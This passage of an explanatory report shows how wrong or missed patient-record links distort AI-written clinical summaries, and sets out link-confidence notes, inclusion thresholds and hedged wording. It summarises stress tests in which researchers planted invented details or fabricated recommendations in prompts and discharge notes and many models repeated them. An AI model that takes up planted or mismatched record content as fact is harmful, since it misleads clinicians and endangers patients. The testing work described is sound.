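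To review a doubtful match, however, the model needs more evidence than the fields already scored. The trade site DHInsights gives a typical case: two records with the same name and address but different birth dates, which could belong to a father and son or to one man whose birth date was mistyped. If the model sees only those fields, its answer will reflect the prompt's default. It can help if it can also read former names, previous addresses or letters in the file. Linda Hayes's record, at odds of about 1 to 4, is a good candidate for this review, provided that a search on something other than surname has found it.

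Some of the worst errors never reach the reviewer. Twins who share an address can score far above any range set for review, so the software would link their records automatically. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026) proposes choosing pairs for people to check by the pattern of agreement and by demographic group, as well as by score. A similar rule could send the model every pair of records with the same birth date and address but different first names, regardless of score.

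Fixed rules can also guard against the model's linking errors. Pavani and colleagues set the match probability to zero when two records both had an identifier and the identifiers clearly disagreed. On restaurant listings, this raised cluster purity, a measure of how well groups exclude records from other entities, from 53% to 84%. They required a higher score when few fields were filled in, because a nearly empty record has little information that could reveal a mismatch. Before joining two groups, they compared up to three records from each, and a single failed comparison blocked the merge. An absolute veto is less safe with patient records, because a clerk's mistake in an identifier would permanently block a correct link.

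Some hybrids use a model to help group records rather than to review matches. *Linking patient records at scale*, from the health-data company Truveta, describes a trained language model that turns each patient's identity details into a list of numbers. Software groups the records by those numbers, alongside fixed rules that give predictable results.

When a model reviews the doubtful pairs, it makes sense to give it more power to refuse a link than to create one. A wrongly accepted record makes the same stranger's next record easier to accept, whereas a refused one can go to a person or wait for better evidence. Waiting also carries risk, since the dentist needs to know about Linda's blood thinner before the extraction. The model could therefore accept a link when it can cite a specific document that supports it, such as the heart clinic's letter about her remarriage, and staff could check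 that document before treatment.

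## How a wrong or missing link changes a generated summary

After matching software links a set of records to Linda Moore, an assistant summarizes them in a few paragraphs for her dentist. To do this, software retrieves the documents, removes repeats, reconciles conflicting lists and writes the text. Every step treats the records as one woman's, so none is likely to correct a linkage error, and several make it harder to see.

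### Retrieval

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford's ChatEHR gathers a chart. A clinician selects data sources and a time range, and ChatEHR assembles the matching records into one bundle. If the bundle is too long for the language model, ChatEHR splits it, sends the parts to the model in parallel and combines the answers. In the first three months after the launch in September 2025, more than half of the sessions included records from outside exchanges.

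Those outside records can be very valuable. One user described a team that had run almost 70 stains on a lymph node biopsy without identifying the cancer. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another institution, which led the team to a definitive answer. If that record had belonged to another patient, the team would have had equally convincing evidence for the wrong cancer.

Most of the data reaches ChatEHR in FHIR, a standard format in which a test result is a separate item that points to a patient entry containing the name and birth date. If an index has merged the two Linda Moores, both women's results can point to the same entry, and the bundle may not include the birth date on the stranger's laboratory report.

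The time range matters too. Suppose Linda asks for her summary in September and the software fetches only the past six months of records. It misses her own February result of 5.4%, so the only HbA1c it fetches is the stranger's 8.4% from June. A longer range would at least have included both values, which are very different. Splitting a long chart can also hide the difference, because the model may process the February and June results separately.

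A missed link leaves even less evidence of the error than a wrong link does. If the record of Linda's blood thinner isn't linked to her, a search for blood thinners in her records returns nothing, just as it would if she took none.

### Removal of repeats

Records from several institutions repeat many of the same facts, so software typically keeps one entry for each drug, test and date. If the other Linda Moore also takes lisinopril at the same dose, the software may keep her entry, with her doctor's name and start date, instead of the patient's. The drug and dose are still right for the patient, so nobody is likely to notice that the entry came from another woman's chart.

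Several mentions of diabetes would probably remain after the software removes duplicates, because the other woman's laboratory result, clinic letter and hospital discharge note all word it differently. To a model or a hurried doctor, three documents that agree look like strong confirmation, but all three may have entered the record through the same matching mistake.

A missed link removes duplicate entries that would have protected Linda from clerical mistakes. If her hospital and her heart clinic both record her drugs, the summary can still include a drug that one of them omits. Without the clinic's records, a single omission by a hospital clerk is enough to leave the drug out.

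### Reconciliation

Software then has to determine which entries are current. Suppose the false link also brought in a clinic record that lists the diabetes drug metformin and "no known allergies" for the other Linda Moore. Our Linda's hospital recorded her penicillin allergy in 2019. The heart clinic, whose records are missing, prescribes her blood thinner and recently raised her dose of lisinopril. The table shows what three simple rules would do in this case.

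| Rule | With the stranger's records added | With the heart clinic's records missing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every entry | Linda keeps her penicillin allergy but gains metformin | The blood thinner is absent |
| The newest entry wins | "No known allergies" replaces her penicillin allergy, and 8.4% replaces 5.4% | The blood thinner is absent, and the old lisinopril dose looks current |
| Keep only what two institutions list | Metformin drops out, unless two of the other woman's institutions came in | The blood thinner is absent, and lisinopril drops out because only the hospital now lists it |

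Keeping every entry is the safest rule for allergies, because a stranger's record can add an allergy but cannot delete one. Keeping only the newest entry makes sense for test results, but with allergies it could lead the dentist to prescribe amoxicillin, a penicillin, to a woman who is allergic to it. Requiring two sources filters out some false links but makes every missed link worse.

Language models can reconcile entries without fixed rules, but they are weak at this even when every record is the patient's own. In *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash on 2,257 health questions, each paired with one of 1,945 real, de-identified records. Clinicians reviewed a subset of 95. The problems they flagged most often included how the model handled missing data, which missed links produce,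 and conflicting entries, which false links produce.

Automated raters found mistakes about time in 5.7% of answers that drew on full clinical notes, compared with 2.8% of answers that drew on a basic list of conditions and medications. The model sometimes treated discontinued drugs as current, or used old laboratory values instead of the latest ones. In a chart that mixes two patients' records, such a mistake could occasionally help, if the model skipped a newer value that belonged to the other patient. It could just as easily present the other patient's discontinued drug as current.

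### Writing

When a model summarizes results in a paragraph instead of a list, it connects them for the reader. According to Linda's first summary, her HbA1c rose between February and June. Both results are in the sources, but the model added "rose", which is true only if both blood samples came from the same woman. If the bundle also includes the metformin, the model can easily write that Linda developed diabetes over the spring and began treatment. No document contains that story, although each part of it is based on one.

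The documents differ visibly in their letterheads, addresses, doctors and telephone numbers, and sometimes in birth dates. A person reading them might question a letter that gives the birth date as 5 March instead of 4 March. The summary omits these details, as the model's instructions ask, because a dentist doesn't need letterheads in a briefing. ChatEHR's instructions describe the notes in five places as belonging to a single or specific patient. This is a sensible guard against bringing in outside material, but it gives the model no reason to question whether the notes belong together.

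When records are missing, shortening the text can cause a different error, in which a statement about the records becomes a statement about Linda. The software's search supports only a sentence like "the records received contain no blood thinner". A model writing a short list may reduce this to "no blood thinner recorded", and the dentist's assistant may copy that onto a form as "blood thinners: none". The heart clinic's prescription contradicts only the entry on the form, which is the version the dentist will use.

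ChatEHR's instructions partly guard against this. If the model can't find an answer, it should explain that the data do not contain it or that it may fall outside the selected time range. But neither explanation would lead a doctor to look for a chart under the name Hayes.

A model sometimes invents information that is missing from the record. When Sayres and colleagues asked about missing mammogram results, the model with full notes pointed out that they were missing, while the model with only the basic list made up results. Such inventions were rare in their test, but the example suggests that a missed link can lead a model to invent results as well as omit them, because it leaves less information in the record.

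A false link can also make an answer too narrow. When asked how to treat skin redness, the model in the same study suggested only causes that fitted the patient's recorded history, which the clinicians judged potentially harmful. Similarly, if Linda's record included a stranger's diabetes and she asked why she was tired, the model could leave out likelier explanations.

### Why the usual check passes

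Developers commonly test a summary for faithfulness, or whether its sources support it. ChatEHR's check splits the summary and the patient's record into overlapping 500-character pieces. For each piece of the summary, it retrieves up to 200 of the most similar pieces of the record, and a second language model decides whether they support the facts in that piece.

Shah and colleagues ran this check on 719 summaries written between September and December 2025 and found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. An average of 0.73 had no basis in the record, and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had no more than one unsupported claim. In an earlier pilot, reviewers found that most errors involved the order of events, confused numbers, actions attributed to the wrong person, or mistakes about the care plan.

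The averages depend on how strict the check is. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, measured this with AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. When they changed only the reviewing model's instructions, from strict to lenient, the share of suspected errors that it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

No setting of that kind would catch the errors in Linda's summary, because the records in the bundle support every claim in it. A better checker would not help, because checkers are already good at this task. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which the best checker, working from the patient's record, agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. Clinicians who had only the same mixed record would probably also accept the stranger's diabetes as Linda's.

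A summary can mislead even when it matches its source and every record belongs to the patient. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) describes a summary that copied a recommendation word for word from an earlier note. By discharge, the patient was gravely ill and the recommendation was wrong.

The check may even penalise a useful warning. Under its instructions, a fact is unsupported if a reader could infer it only from outside knowledge. If the assistant wrote "the June result may belong to another patient", nothing in the record would support this, so the sentence would probably count as an error. A developer who tuned the assistant to score higher would then train it to leave out the warning Linda needs.

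Helpfulness ratings can also miss a wrong link. Sayres and colleagues paired each question with a record it plausibly fitted, and raters judged the answers against that record. On a scale from −1 to 1, clinicians rated overall helpfulness at 0.13 when the model had no record and 0.53 when it had the basic list. This was a reasonable way to measure whether records help, but raters who take the record as given will reward an answer for fitting it, even if the record belongs to another patient.

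Checking a summary against its source records cannot reveal what a missed link left out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that automated judges often fail to notice omissions, but even a perfect judge could only compare the summary with the records it had received, which do not include the heart clinic's letter.

### The chance that at least one link is wrong

An error rate that looks small for one link grows when a summary draws on many. Suppose the assistant joins six outside records to Linda's hospital chart, and each link has a 0.5% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, the chance of a mixed chart is:

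1 − 0.995⁶ = 3.0%

The 0.5% is only an illustration, because measured rates differ widely. Shah and colleagues report that ChatEHR's users query more than 1,500 patient records a week. If half of those records each had six outside links with a 0.5% error rate, about 22 charts a week would contain another person's data. Stanford's real figure could be far lower, since the Los Angeles researchers confirmed no false links among 22,923.

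Missed links add up faster. In Los Angeles the software found an estimated 82.9% of the records that existed. If a patient has records at five other institutions and the software finds each with that probability, the chance that it finds all five is:

0.829⁵ = 39%

So about six patients in ten would have an incomplete chart. This calculation also assumes that linkage errors are independent, which is unrealistic here because the software compares the same details each time. A patient whose surname has changed is hard to match everywhere that still has the old one. Linda's heart clinic has her listed as Hayes, and the hospital where she had an operation during her first marriage may too.

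Suppose instead that four patients in five are easy to match, with each record found 95% of the time, and that the fifth patient's records are each found only 34.5% of the time. The average is still 82.9%, but the results for a patient with five outside records look quite different:

| | Independent misses | One patient in five hard to match |
|---|---|---|
| All five records found | 39% | 62% |
| Three or more records missing | 4% | 16% |

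More patients get a complete chart, but four times as many lose most of their outside history. A summary for a patient in the second group may be short and tidy, like that of someone who is rarely ill. If a patient mentions one clinic whose records are missing, other records are probably missing too.

False links cluster as well. If both Linda Moores live in the same town and use the same laboratory, pharmacy and insurer, software may confuse them at all three. If a chart depends on six links, each with a 0.5% chance of being false, the chance that it is mixed lies between 0.5%, the figure for a single link, and 3%, the sum for all six. Clustering moves the chance towards 0.5%, so fewer charts are mixed, but the mixed charts contain more of the other patient's data.

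### The nearest experiments

No published study appears to have planted linkage errors in patients' records and measured their effect on generated summaries. Research on clinical summaries has mostly used simpler material than linked records. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies published up to June 2024. Nineteen used a single type of text, usually radiology reports. Six analysed the models' failures, and one analysed the risks to patients.

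Several teams have tested other kinds of false information. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, put one invented detail into each prompt, and models elaborated on it in 50–82% of cases, depending on the model and the method. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* describes 300 queries containing invented details such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin". Adding a one-line caution to the prompt lowered the average rate of elaboration from 66% to 44%.

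Members of the same team later added a single fabricated recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, several models accepted one that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. That press release reports nine models and more than a million prompts, while the University of Nebraska Medical Center reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts for the published paper. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) adds that mistakes in realistic discharge notes misled the models more often than mistakes in social media conversations. Errors from a false link also reach the model in genuine hospital documents.

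*Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) extended this kind of test to 10,932 medical questions with misleading context, and models often abandoned their correct answers.

In all of these experiments, a model with enough medical knowledge could have rejected the planted claim, because no such blood test exists and cold milk does not treat bleeding. But an HbA1c of 8.4% is an ordinary result, and medical knowledge is not enough to determine whose blood it was. This makes another patient's result harder to reject than an invented one, and a general caution in the prompt would probably help less. These studies also mostly tested advice and judgement, whereas a summary is supposed to repeat what the record contains, so a model that repeats the 8.4% has followed its instructions.

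### When the summary goes back into the chart

The closest experiment, in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026), concerns errors that enter a chart through AI-written notes. It used the notes from 300 hospital admissions. A language model produced two versions of each record. In the first, it rephrased one passage of a note. In the second, it also added a diagnosis that was absent from the record, worded as an unconfirmed possibility. Six other models or variants then read each version of the whole record and wrote the section of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay.

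In the model studied most closely, the planted diagnosis reappeared in 24.6% of summaries when it was one that commonly accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it was not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across the other five models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The two models whose summaries scored highest for accuracy on the original records repeated the planted diagnosis most often, so choosing a better summariser may not reduce this problem.

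The models nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and at most 0.6% of summaries stated it as confirmed. Only 2 of 70 comparisons of overall quality scores showed a detectable change, and both changes were small. A hospital that monitored only those scores would have missed the planted diagnoses.

A clinician on the team reviewed 24 cases and judged 14 of the planted diagnoses to be unsupported by the record. Seven of the 14 had reached the summary, and five of those seven seemed likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's treatment. Seven in 14 is not a general rate, because the sample was small and the team chose it so that half of the cases contained a repeated diagnosis, but the review does show that even a hedged mention can matter.

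A stranger's records would probably appear in summaries more often than the planted diagnosis did. That diagnosis was one tentative phrase in a long chart, and longer phrases tended to reappear more often than short ones. The other Linda Moore's diabetes is recorded as a definite laboratory value, perhaps supported by letters and a prescription. But Liu and colleagues tested only open models that hospitals can run themselves, and the strongest commercial models might behave differently.

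Suppose Linda's doctor now saves the assistant's summary in Linda's hospital chart. The diabetes was previously in a laboratory report that belonged to a woman born on 5 March. Now it is also in a note that Linda's doctor filed in Linda's chart, so comparing identity details can't expose the error in the note, just as it can't expose an overlay. The next assistant to read the chart finds diabetes in both a laboratory result and a hospital note, and other hospitals that request Linda's records also receive the note.

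AI-written notes can also degrade later summaries without any planted error. Liu and colleagues inserted AI summaries of earlier notes into the same records and compared the effect with that of inserting copied human text of equal length. When the inserted notes made up a quarter of the record, the share of claims in the final summary that the doctor's own version supported fell by 3.7 percentage points. This drop was about half as large as the ordinary variation between two runs of the same model. Having a model reword copied notes without changing their content made almost no difference, so the harm came from the content of the AI summaries rather than their style. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when models summarise summaries over many rounds.

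AI scribes can put another person's data in a chart even without a linkage error. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), users repeatedly reported notes that confused the patient's history with the caregiver's. Fox and colleagues audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them, including invented patient identities. The scribes had no patient record to work from, and hospitals often supply one, so invented identities may be less common in practice. Where they do occur, a mismatched name or birth date becomes a less reliable sign of a linkage error, because it can also appear in the patient's own notes.

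When someone saves a summary affected by a missed link, the missing information becomes part of the record. "Blood thinners: none" is now an entry with a date and a hospital's name on it. If the heart clinic's records arrive a month later, the software will have to choose between the clinic's prescription and the hospital's newer "none".

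## How an assistant can state doubt about a link

The software that attached the other Linda Moore's June blood test to Linda's file had a match score for the pair, but the language model that writes the dentist's summary usually receives the test without the score. In the bundle, a result added on a doubtful match looks the same as one from Linda's own hospital, so nothing would lead the model to write "this may be someone else's".

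An assistant can report doubt about a link only if an earlier program recorded and kept it. FHIR, the format in which ChatEHR receives most of its data, has several places to store this doubt, but doubt stored in them does not reach the summary.

### What the standard format can carry

HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR, defines a match operation that lets a program search a patient index for records that fit a person. The program sends the details it has, and the index returns a list of patient records, most likely first. Each record must have a score from 0 to 1 and a match grade. In HL7's worked example, a search for a man by name, sex, birth date and record number returns one record graded "certain" at 0.9 and another graded "possible" at 0.2.

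HL7's *MatchGrade* defines four grades. Software may accept a "certain" match automatically. A "probable" match may need further review, for instance by a person, and a "possible" match should be reviewed further. "Certainly not" marks a record known not to match, which an index normally leaves out of its reply.

A program can ask for only the matches the index is certain of. This keeps out many strangers' records, but it also hides probable matches from the assistant. If nothing matches, the index returns an empty list and may add a note, such as a count of records that came close. Of these signals, only the note could reveal a missed link. The heart clinic's index could use it to report that one record nearly matched Linda Moore, but only if it had scored the record for Linda Hayes, which an index that blocks on surname would not have done.

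The score and the grade are part of the reply, not the patient's record. HL7 places the grade on the search entry that wraps each record, so a program that saves only the record loses it. Usually only a link field in the patient entry remains. According to HL7's *Resource Patient*, a link holds a pointer to the other record and one of four types, such as "replaced by" or "see also". It has no field for confidence, so a doubtful link looks the same as a near-certain one. HL7 warns that software that fails to check for links may overlook clinical records and put patients at risk, but that warning covers only missing data.

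FHIR also has a Person entry, meant for registries that gather all the records of one individual. Its links can carry a confidence level, and HL7 lists four, from little or no confidence to very high. These levels come from a US scale for checking the identity of people who log in, so "level 3" doesn't translate into a probability.

The last place is provenance, the stored trail from a statement back to its source. HL7's *Resource Provenance* describes an entry that identifies the person or program that produced a record, when it was produced, and the material used. Software that converts a laboratory's document into FHIR can list itself there as the "assembler" and point to the original. This is most of what someone would need to trace the June test. But the entry has no field for the software's confidence level. It also points to the test without the test pointing back, so a program that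 fetches Linda's results gets no provenance unless it requests it.

### Turning the score into something a model can use

A match score that reaches the assistant can still mislead, because each index calculates scores in its own way. HL7's *Interoperable Digital Identity and Patient Matching*, a guide for US organisations, proposed a shared scale in its first edition. Agreement on first name, surname and birth date scored 0.6, adding a full address raised this to 0.8, and a known chart number scored 0.99. HL7 described the score as "not intended to be a match probability". The guide associates the 0.6 level with sets of details that are 95–98% unique, so reading it as a 60% chance of a match would greatly understate the evidence.

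*Patient $match*, documentation from the health-software company Medplum, sets different cut-offs. It grades a candidate "probable" from 0.65 and "possible" from 0.20, and reserves "certain" for records that satisfy an approved combination of details. HL7 may not set common cut-offs soon, since a working draft of its guide's third edition treats records that share a "golden identifier" as a match and leaves all other cases to the provider's discretion.

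The company that runs the assistant therefore has to convert each score into a link confidence, using record pairs from its own patients that are already known to match or not match. It can then attach a short link note to every outside item. For the June test, the note might read: "Source: commercial laboratory. Name and sex agree. Birth date differs by one day. No address or telephone on file. Link confidence 0.6. Nobody has reviewed this link." The last sentence follows the recommendation in HL7's first edition that match results show whether a person has checked the grouping.

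The note has to be attached to each result. A single list at the top of the bundle would fail when ChatEHR splits a long chart into parts, because the part with the June test might not include the list. Software that removes duplicate entries must also keep the notes from the entries it drops. Otherwise, a doubtful copy of a drug entry could replace a sound one with no record of the change.

Including the link note in a faithfulness check also keeps the check from penalising a warning about the June result, because the note is the source for that warning.

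### When a doubtful record belongs in the summary

Let *p* be the link confidence, *B* the benefit of including a record that is the patient's, and *H* the harm of including one that is not. The expected gain from including it is:

gain = *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *H*

This is above zero when:

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If wrongly including a record does four times as much harm as correctly including one does good, the threshold for inclusion is a link confidence of 4/5, or 0.8. The assistant would therefore leave out the June test at a link confidence of 0.6.

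*H* and *B* depend on the item as well as on the record it came from. If the assistant uses a stranger's penicillin allergy, Linda gets a different antibiotic, but if it leaves out her own, she could have a severe reaction. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 0.1. "No known allergies" needs a higher threshold because a stranger's entry could cancel a real allergy. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 0.99. When the probability that the record is Linda's falls between these thresholds, software that makes one decision for the whole record will get one of the items wrong.

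The confidence an assistant needs also depends on who will read its answer. Showing a patient a stranger's test result harms both the patient and the stranger. HL7's ballot draft of the guide's second edition requires a higher minimum confidence when health data go to someone other than a healthcare organisation covered by the privacy law. In the formula, that means a larger *H*.

Including and omitting are not the only choices. The assistant can show the record apart from the main summary, with a label. Suppose that this preserves 80% of the benefit when the record is the patient's, causes only 10% of the harm when it is not, and always costs the reader some attention, worth 0.1. With *B* = 1 and *H* = 4, the expected gains are:

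| Link confidence | Include in the summary | Show apart, labelled | Leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −2.50 | −0.14 | 0 |
| 0.60 | −1.00 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0 |

Showing the record separately is now the best choice when the probability that it belongs to the patient is between about 0.42 and 0.92. The threshold for full inclusion has risen from 0.8 to 0.92 because the assistant no longer has to include a fairly likely record to avoid losing it.

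The same arithmetic helps with missed links. Suppose a search on telephone number finds the heart clinic's record for Linda Hayes, but the number is old and the link confidence is only 0.2. For a dentist planning an extraction, a false warning about a blood thinner leads to an extra phone call, while a missed one could mean serious bleeding. If *B* is 9 and *H* is 1, showing the record separately gains 1.26, including it gains 1.0 and leaving it out gains nothing, so the assistant should tell the dentist about the record even though it is probably someone else's.

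All of these inputs except *p* are judgements, and clinicians should set them for each kind of item before the software runs. Ordinary code should do the comparison with the threshold. Han and colleagues found, in work on companies, that language models accept wrong records more readily as the set of records grows, so a model that applied the rule itself might apply it more loosely to patients with long charts. The value of *p* also needs checking. If links marked 0.95 are right only 88% of the time, they should go in the labelled group.

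### Wording for a clinician and for a patient

The bands below use the thresholds from the table, and the last row covers a search that found nothing.

| Situation | What the assistant does | To the dentist | To Linda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.92 | Includes the item and names its source | "HbA1c 5.4% in February (commercial laboratory)." | "Your blood sugar test in February was in the normal range." |
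| Confidence from 0.42 to 0.92 | Shows the item apart | "Left out of this summary: HbA1c 8.4% in June, under the same name but a birth date one day later. Confirm with the laboratory before using it." | "A laboratory sent a result that may not be yours, so I have left it out. Where have you had blood taken this year, and in which months?" |
| Confidence below 0.42 | Leaves the item out, unless missing it would be dangerous | Nothing, or "A record under another surname lists a blood thinner. It may not be hers. Ask before the extraction." | Nothing, or "Do you take a blood thinner?" |
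| No record found | States which sources the search covered | "No blood thinner in the records received, which cover one hospital and one laboratory. Ask about other clinics and former names." | "I found no blood thinner, but I may not have all your records. Do you take one? Have you ever used another surname?" |

The assistant tells the dentist the specific discrepancy, because "low confidence" gives the dentist nothing to check. It tells Linda less, because the 8.4% and the birth date of 5 March may be another woman's private information, and asking Linda about them would disclose them. HL7's guide similarly says that a trusted system may use matching to tell a patient that other people's records might be mixed in with theirs, and should help to fix this without exposing anyone else's data.

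Linda's question in the second row is open-ended for the same reason, and also because open-ended questions give better evidence. People who are asked "Did you have a blood test in June?" may agree because they vaguely remember one. Someone who answers an open-ended question with "only in February" has contradicted the June record without having seen it.

One good question can settle a doubtful link. Suppose the link confidence for the June test starts at 0.6. When asked, 95% of patients who had the test mention a June test at that laboratory, and 5% of patients who didn't have it mention one. If Linda mentions it, the link confidence rises to 0.97, and if she doesn't, it falls to 0.07. Both values are outside the middle band. Asking her to confirm her name would barely change the confidence, because the two women share that name.

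Evidence from a related problem suggests that such questions work. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) describes a program placed between the user and a chatbot. The program listed the answers that an incomplete question could support, worked out which missing facts would separate them, and asked about those. Across five language models, the exact diagnosis ranked first in 57.7–71.1% of 1,034 cases, compared with at most 11.0% when the models answered directly or only rephrased the question. The test favoured asking, because the researchers withheld the deciding facts and revealed them only in response to questions. It also concerned symptoms, not links. But the design carries over well, because a fixed procedure chose what to ask and the language model only worded it.

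When a doctor prepares for an appointment, the patient isn't there to answer a question about the link. The assistant can add the question to the check-in form or direct it to the laboratory, whose staff can look up the birth date and address on the original order.

### Summarising with and without the doubtful record

Statisticians who study linked files also seldom know which links are wrong. *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error* (Slawski, 2025) examines two shortcuts for estimating a treatment's effect from such files. The first is to ignore the false links. If the treatments are in one file, the outcomes are in another, and 10% of links are false at random, the estimated effect shrinks to 90% of its true size, so a treatment that lowers blood pressure by 5 points appears to lower it by 4.5. The second is to keep only links that a reviewer has confirmed.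 This can also bias the estimate, because some kinds of people are easier to link than others and the estimate reflects them more than the rest.

An assistant that accepts only definite matches writes full summaries for people who have kept the same name and address, but thin ones for women who have changed theirs.

Slawski's remedy treats the correctness of each link as a missing value, estimates it from the data, and uses the estimates to reweight the links. Earlier researchers used multiple imputation, drawing many plausible sets of the uncertain links and repeating the analysis on each. The more the results differ, the more the uncertain links matter to that question, and the wider the final estimate's margin of error should be.

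A summary cannot average its versions, since no patient is 60% diabetic. But the software can generate the summary once without the doubtful record and once with it, and report what changes:

| Doubtful record | Summary without it | Summary with it | Effect on the extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| June blood test, confidence 0.6 | Last HbA1c 5.4%, no diabetes | Last HbA1c 8.4%, probable diabetes | Dentist may want blood sugar under control first |
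| Heart clinic record for Linda Hayes, confidence 0.2 | No blood thinner listed | Takes a blood thinner | Dentist must plan for bleeding |

If the June record had contained only a normal cholesterol result, the two versions would have led the dentist to the same plan, and the assistant could have left the doubt out of the summary.

The comparison should cover lists of diagnoses, drugs, allergies and latest results. Two runs of the same model on identical records differ in wording and sometimes in content, so comparing paragraphs would show changes unrelated to the link. Even with lists, the software needs to repeat a run or use fixed extraction rules before it attributes a difference to the record.

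Several doubtful records make the comparison harder. Five records can be included or left out in 32 combinations. Dropping one at a time needs only six summaries, but it can miss links that matter. If the other Linda's blood test and clinic letter have both come in, removing either one leaves diabetes in the other, so the software would classify both links as unimportant. It has to remove together all the records that would belong to the same stranger, such as everything with a birth date of 5 March. It cannot do this for a record that no search has retrieved, which is why the wording for an empty search lists the sources instead.

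### Do models admit that evidence is missing or conflicting?

Link notes help only if the model acts on them. Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *PatientFlowSynth*, tested a similar skill at Oracle Health. They built 18,000 tasks from the charts of 225 synthetic patients. A typical task asks whether a patient received a certain vaccine at the most recent completed visit. The chart comes in four versions, in which the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is missing or conflicts. The model has to answer accordingly and cite the records it used.

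In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 3,600 tasks twice, with and without a hint that FHIR marks a completed visit as "finished". Strict success, which requires the right answer, a proper search and exactly the right citations, rose from 40.7% without the hint to 51.3% with it. But on the 900 tasks where evidence was missing, the share of correct "insufficient evidence" answers fell from 49.2% to 29.3%.

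Counting admissions of ignorance can overstate a model's honesty. Without the hint, the model found the right visit in 661 of the 900 cases, and some of its "insufficient evidence" answers were correct only because it had failed to look in the right place. With the hint, it found the visit every time but often misread the record. In 169 of the 226 answers that went from right to wrong, the model now said that the evidence supported the claim. A missed link can also make an assistant sound careful by accident. It may report no evidence of a blood thinner only because the heart clinic's record was never in the bundle.

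In a separate test on edited charts of 74 real, de-identified patients, Cuturrufo and colleagues told the models exactly which record states count as support, refutation or neither. With these rules, Luna and its sister model Terra each labelled all 148 missing-evidence cases correctly, up from 1 and none respectively. The test measures how well models follow rules they are given, and writing a link note requires the same ability. A prompt should therefore define what the model must write at each level of confidence, instead of asking it to be careful.

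Incomplete guidance can be worse than no guidance. One note about laboratory results described which statuses make a result usable but omitted the requirement that the result contain a value. In the missing-evidence cases, Luna's unsupported claims rose from 3 of 32 to 15 of 32. A developer who wrote "treat links above 0.92 as the patient's" but gave no instruction for other links might see a similar effect. The benefit of guidance also varied by model, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear gain in the visit experiment. Every task used one patient's chart, so the study does not show how models handle doubt about whose chart it is.

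The confidence figure in the link note should come from the matching software rather than the language model. Qwen2.5-32B was nearly certain of most of its wrong matches, while Splink's probabilities were close to its real accuracy. The software should first be checked against known pairs, and the model should then repeat the software's figure or put it into words.

### How readers take a hedge

Clinicians can recognise missing and conflicting evidence when the terms are defined for them. Two reviewers in the PatientFlowSynth study, working separately with definitions and examples, matched the reference answer on all nine missing-evidence cases and all nine conflicting ones. But an emergency physician who audited 20 other cases raised concerns about the display in all five missing-evidence cases and four of the five conflicting ones, usually asking for a clearer way to tell absence, refutation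 and conflict apart. "No blood thinner recorded" is unclear in the same way, because it could mean that a doctor asked and the patient takes none, or that nobody looked.

A doubtful record is safer under its own heading, with the reason for the doubt and the step that would resolve it, than as a hedged entry in the problem list. The clinician's review in Liu and colleagues' experiment suggested that even a hedged mention of a planted diagnosis can change a patient's care, though nobody observed doctors acting on the summaries. "Possible diabetes" in Linda's problem list might therefore affect her care much as "diabetes" would.

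### Warnings that people stop reading

One objection to stating doubt is that people ignore constant warnings. OpenAI already tells users that their connected information may be incomplete or out of date, but this applies equally to a perfect chart and one that badly mixes patients' records. A dentist who sees the warning on every summary can't tell from it whether Linda's chart contains someone else's records.

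If an assistant warned about every link, almost all of its warnings would be false alarms. On the earlier assumptions for ChatEHR, the charts its users query in a week contain roughly 4,500 outside links, of which about 22 are false, so about one warning in 200 would be right. If the software marked only 5% of links as doubtful, and these included two thirds of the false ones, users would see about 225 warnings a week and one in 15 would be right. If the assistant showed only the doubts that would change a diagnosis, a drug or an allergy, and these were a tenth of the total, about 22 warnings would remain each week across the whole hospital.

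The with-and-without comparison provides that last filter. The decision rule supports the same conclusion, because it already accounts for the burden a warning places on the reader. In the earlier example, the middle band disappears once that burden reaches 0.56, more than half the benefit of a correctly included record. Warnings also stop helping when readers skip them, so a hospital that shows too many eventually gains nothing from showing a record apart.

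The filter works best when the software knows the decision, as it does with Linda's extraction. A question such as "What should I know about my health?" isn't tied to a single decision, so a developer would have to fall back on a fixed list of items that always matter, such as allergies, blood thinners and cancer diagnoses. The filter also removes doubts that matter to somebody else. A kidney result with a doubtful link may not affect a filling, but it could change the dose of a drug that another doctor prescribes next month from the same saved summary. The software should therefore store every link note with the summary, including those it did not display, so that the next assistant can apply the filter again for its own reader.

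## Undoing a wrong link after a summary has been written

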